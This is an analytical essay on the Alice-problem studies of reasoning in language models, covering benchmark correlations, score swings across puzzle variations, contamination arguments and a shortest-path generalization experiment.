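The table lists the average score on AIW Friends alongside scores on two benchmarks. MATH-500 has 500 competition-style mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

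| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 0.890 | 0.601 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.973 | 0.715 | 0.588 |
| DS-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 0.945 | 0.652 | 0.537 |
| o1-mini | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.529 |
| DS-R1-Distilled-Llama-8B | 0.891 | 0.490 | 0.150 |
| DS-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 0.928 | 0.491 | 0.107 |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 0.900 | 0.537 | 0.070 |
| DS-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 0.943 | 0.621 | 0.003 |

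Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of this kind can't detect the weakness. The MATH-500 scores support this, since their correlation with AIW Friends across the eight models is only about 0.08, though all eight scored between 0.89 and 0.97, which leaves little room for a correlation. GPQA Diamond has a higher correlation of 0.62, or 0.81 without the model in the last row. Eight models are too few for a firm estimate, but a high score on hard science questions does seem to help predict the average score on this easy puzzle, although it can't be used to predict swings between variations.

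The model in the last row solved 94% of the competition problems but almost none of the AIW Friends trials, while other models of the same size did well. A consistent misreading of the question or a technical fault could produce a rate of 0.003. The authors list a temperature of 0.1 for all the models they tested, whereas DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7 for its R1 series because lower settings can lead to endless repetition. Reading the saved responses would show which explanation is right.

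Reasoning models did far better than conventional ones. On average across AIW Friends, AIW+ and Colleague Circles, most of the larger open reasoning models scored between 0.3 and 0.6, while the largest conventional models scored below 0.2. DeepSeek made R1 by further training one of those conventional models, DeepSeek-V3, so network size can't explain the difference between their scores.

A leak is also unlikely to explain much of this improvement. The model s1.1-32B is a conventional model, Qwen 2.5 32B, further trained on only 1,000 pieces of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which Nezhurina and colleagues describe as unrelated to the Alice problem. It outscored R1 itself on AIW Friends. Practice in reasoning at length about other problems evidently helped with this one, which is a form of generalization.

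The swings remained, however. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) asked several reasoning models each variation of AIW Friends 100 times as part of *OpenThoughts*, a project to build open training data for such models. OpenThinker-32B, one of the project's models, scored close to 1 when Alice had two or four female friends and close to 0 when she had six. Chance can't explain a difference this large over 100 trials per variation. The order in which the problem mentions the friends might contribute, because the female friends come first in the two easy cases and the male friends come first in the hard one. The result isn't an independent replication, since Nezhurina and Jitsev are coauthors of *OpenThoughts*.

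On AIW+, the 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama model (trained on another model's written reasoning) scored nearly 1 on two variations but below 0.4 on a third. In the third, the father's brother has five nephews and nieces, and Alice and her siblings account for all five. The subtraction gives 5 − 5 = 0, so the father's two sisters have no children. The method is the same, but a solver could take the zero for a sign of a mistake, so it is debatable whether the variations are equally hard.

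### The strongest exceptions

OpenAI's o1-preview was an exception, scoring close to 1 on all variations of three problems (the original, AIW Ext and AIW+) and showing only small swings on AIW Friends. The smaller o1-mini's scores already swung on AIW Ext and fell close to 0 on AIW+. OpenAI had reported that o1-mini did better than o1-preview on competition mathematics, so those results did not reveal this difference in reliability.

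Colleague Circles was the only puzzle on which o1-preview clearly faltered. Its rate of correct answers was below 0.6 with six female colleagues in Alice's circle and above 0.8 with one. Nezhurina and colleagues count this as evidence that even the strongest models aren't robust, but the evidence is weak. With 30 trials per variation, the minimum in their study, the difference between rates of 0.6 and 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.12, so a gap of 0.2 is less than two standard errors. Picking the most different pair from six variations also makes such a gap more likely to appear by chance.

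The result for o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, is much stronger. Its scores varied only a little on AIW Friends, but on Colleague Circles its score fell from above 0.9 to below 0.1 when the number of Alice's female colleagues changed from one to six. Low temperature is an unlikely cause if o3-mini, like the o1 models, ran at a temperature that users couldn't lower.

The puzzle itself may still explain the swings. Matilda belongs to Alice's circle, and if Alice has only one female colleague, that colleague must be Matilda. If Alice has six, a solver who overlooks the words "in total" may count Matilda as a seventh and answer 8 instead of 7. Nezhurina and her coauthors report that DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini, o3-mini and the larger distilled models had remarkably similar patterns of success across the six variations. Models from different companies might share a weakness, or some variations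 might be easier to misread than others. If people misread them too, the assumption that the variations are equally difficult would be wrong. If people didn't, o3-mini's drop would be one of the clearest swings in the study.

### Can a success count against the thesis?

Nezhurina and colleagues say they can't rule out contamination for closed models that succeed, such as o1-preview. They are right, because outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data. But a critic can answer that this caveat shields their thesis from counter-evidence. If every failure shows a generalization deficit and every success may be due to a leak, then no result on a published problem can be evidence that a model generalizes well. Nezhurina and colleagues themselves apply Karl Popper's principle of falsifiability, that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, to the claim that models are strong. The principle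 applies equally to the claim that models generalize weakly.

Their own experiment also weakens the leak explanation for o1-preview. Llama 3.1 8B learned the original problem from examples but still failed AIW Ext. If larger models learn just as narrowly, o1-preview's near-perfect scores would require separate leaks of the original, AIW Ext and AIW+. If o1-preview learned one leaked template and worked out the others, it generalized. Both are possible, but a leak of any single version explains less of a model's success when the model also solves many others.

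Testing models on new problems avoids the effect of leaked answers. Colleague Circles was new, but it was also harder than the earlier puzzles, so a model could score lower on it either because the answers had not leaked or because the problem was harder. A cleaner test would use a problem that is no harder than the original and was written after the model's release.

Nezhurina and her colleagues propose generating problems systematically, because their own variations lack diversity. A program could choose the relationships, numbers and order of mention at random, compute the correct answer, and produce thousands of problems for each new model. This would also reduce the influence of odd cases such as a single sister. Developers could train on the output of a public generator, so the testers would have to keep some templates private. A model that had trained on the public templates and then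 solved problems from the private ones would have passed a real test of generalization.

### Generalization with known training data

Researchers can avoid the question of leaks by training models themselves. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to find the shortest path between two points on a grid map. The models first trained on random walks over all the maps, which taught them which points were neighbors. They then trained on shortest paths from only one map, with 2,000 points, and had to find them on three others. They answered with a list of moves, without any written reasoning.

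The models transferred the skill to new maps very well. After training on a small number of examples, each with a different question, they solved 94% of the new problems. Success fell to 82% when the same number of examples covered fewer questions, with 32 solutions to each.

The success rate fell on paths longer than any in training, to 77% for paths of 21 to 30 steps and 53% for paths of 31 to 40 steps. To find out why, Tong and colleagues cut each long path into two shorter ones. Even when a model could solve both halves separately, it solved the whole path only 81% of the time for paths of 21 to 30 steps and 59% for paths of 31 to 40 steps. Taking the most common of ten answers raised the scores, but they still declined as paths got longer.

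The variations of the Alice problem resemble the new maps more than the longer paths, because the details change but the solution stays equally short. Networks of the same general type can therefore learn a rule that still works after such changes, at least when their training concentrates on a single task. The finding about different questions also fits the Llama experiment, in which the examples came from one template and the benefit was narrow. Repeating that experiment with fifty templates and testing the model on a fifty-first would be informative. The models in the shortest-path study are tiny by commercial standards, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how often a current chatbot would fail.

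### The evidence in late 2026

The core list of models in the journal version ends with o3-mini, from January 2025. The latest model in that version's comparison with benchmarks is OpenThoughts3-7B, apparently the model that Guha and colleagues released in June 2025 as OpenThinker3-7B. A limited search found no results on the Alice problem for later models. Good First Issue's *LAION-AI repositories*, a directory page for open-source projects, dates the last change to the study's code and data to 4 February 2026 but does not describe it. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still uses Claude 3 Opus's wrong answer from 2024 to illustrate the problem.

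Other tests give only indirect evidence. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, could score well on benchmarks and still struggle with counterfactual problems and with changes in the type or difficulty of the questions. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) used 270 puzzles with three to eight correct solutions each. They describe the puzzles as simple enough for both people and models to solve reliably, which suggests that leading models can now generally solve easy puzzles. They found that models varied less than people in which correct solutions they chose, but this does not show whether a model keeps getting the right answer when the numbers in a problem change.

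An informal test on a personal blog is closer in spirit to the Alice problem, but it uses only one trick question, so it can't show how often any of these models would pass. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by chorrocks, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 passed, while Grok 4.3 passed in its fast mode but failed in the mode that automatically chooses how much to reason.

A model can succeed in advanced mathematics and still be inconsistent on easy problems, because a search for a proof needs to succeed only once and a checker can discard the failures. If each attempt at a proof had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Someone who asks a chatbot about Alice's brother usually asks once and has no checker, so what matters to them is how often a single answer is right.
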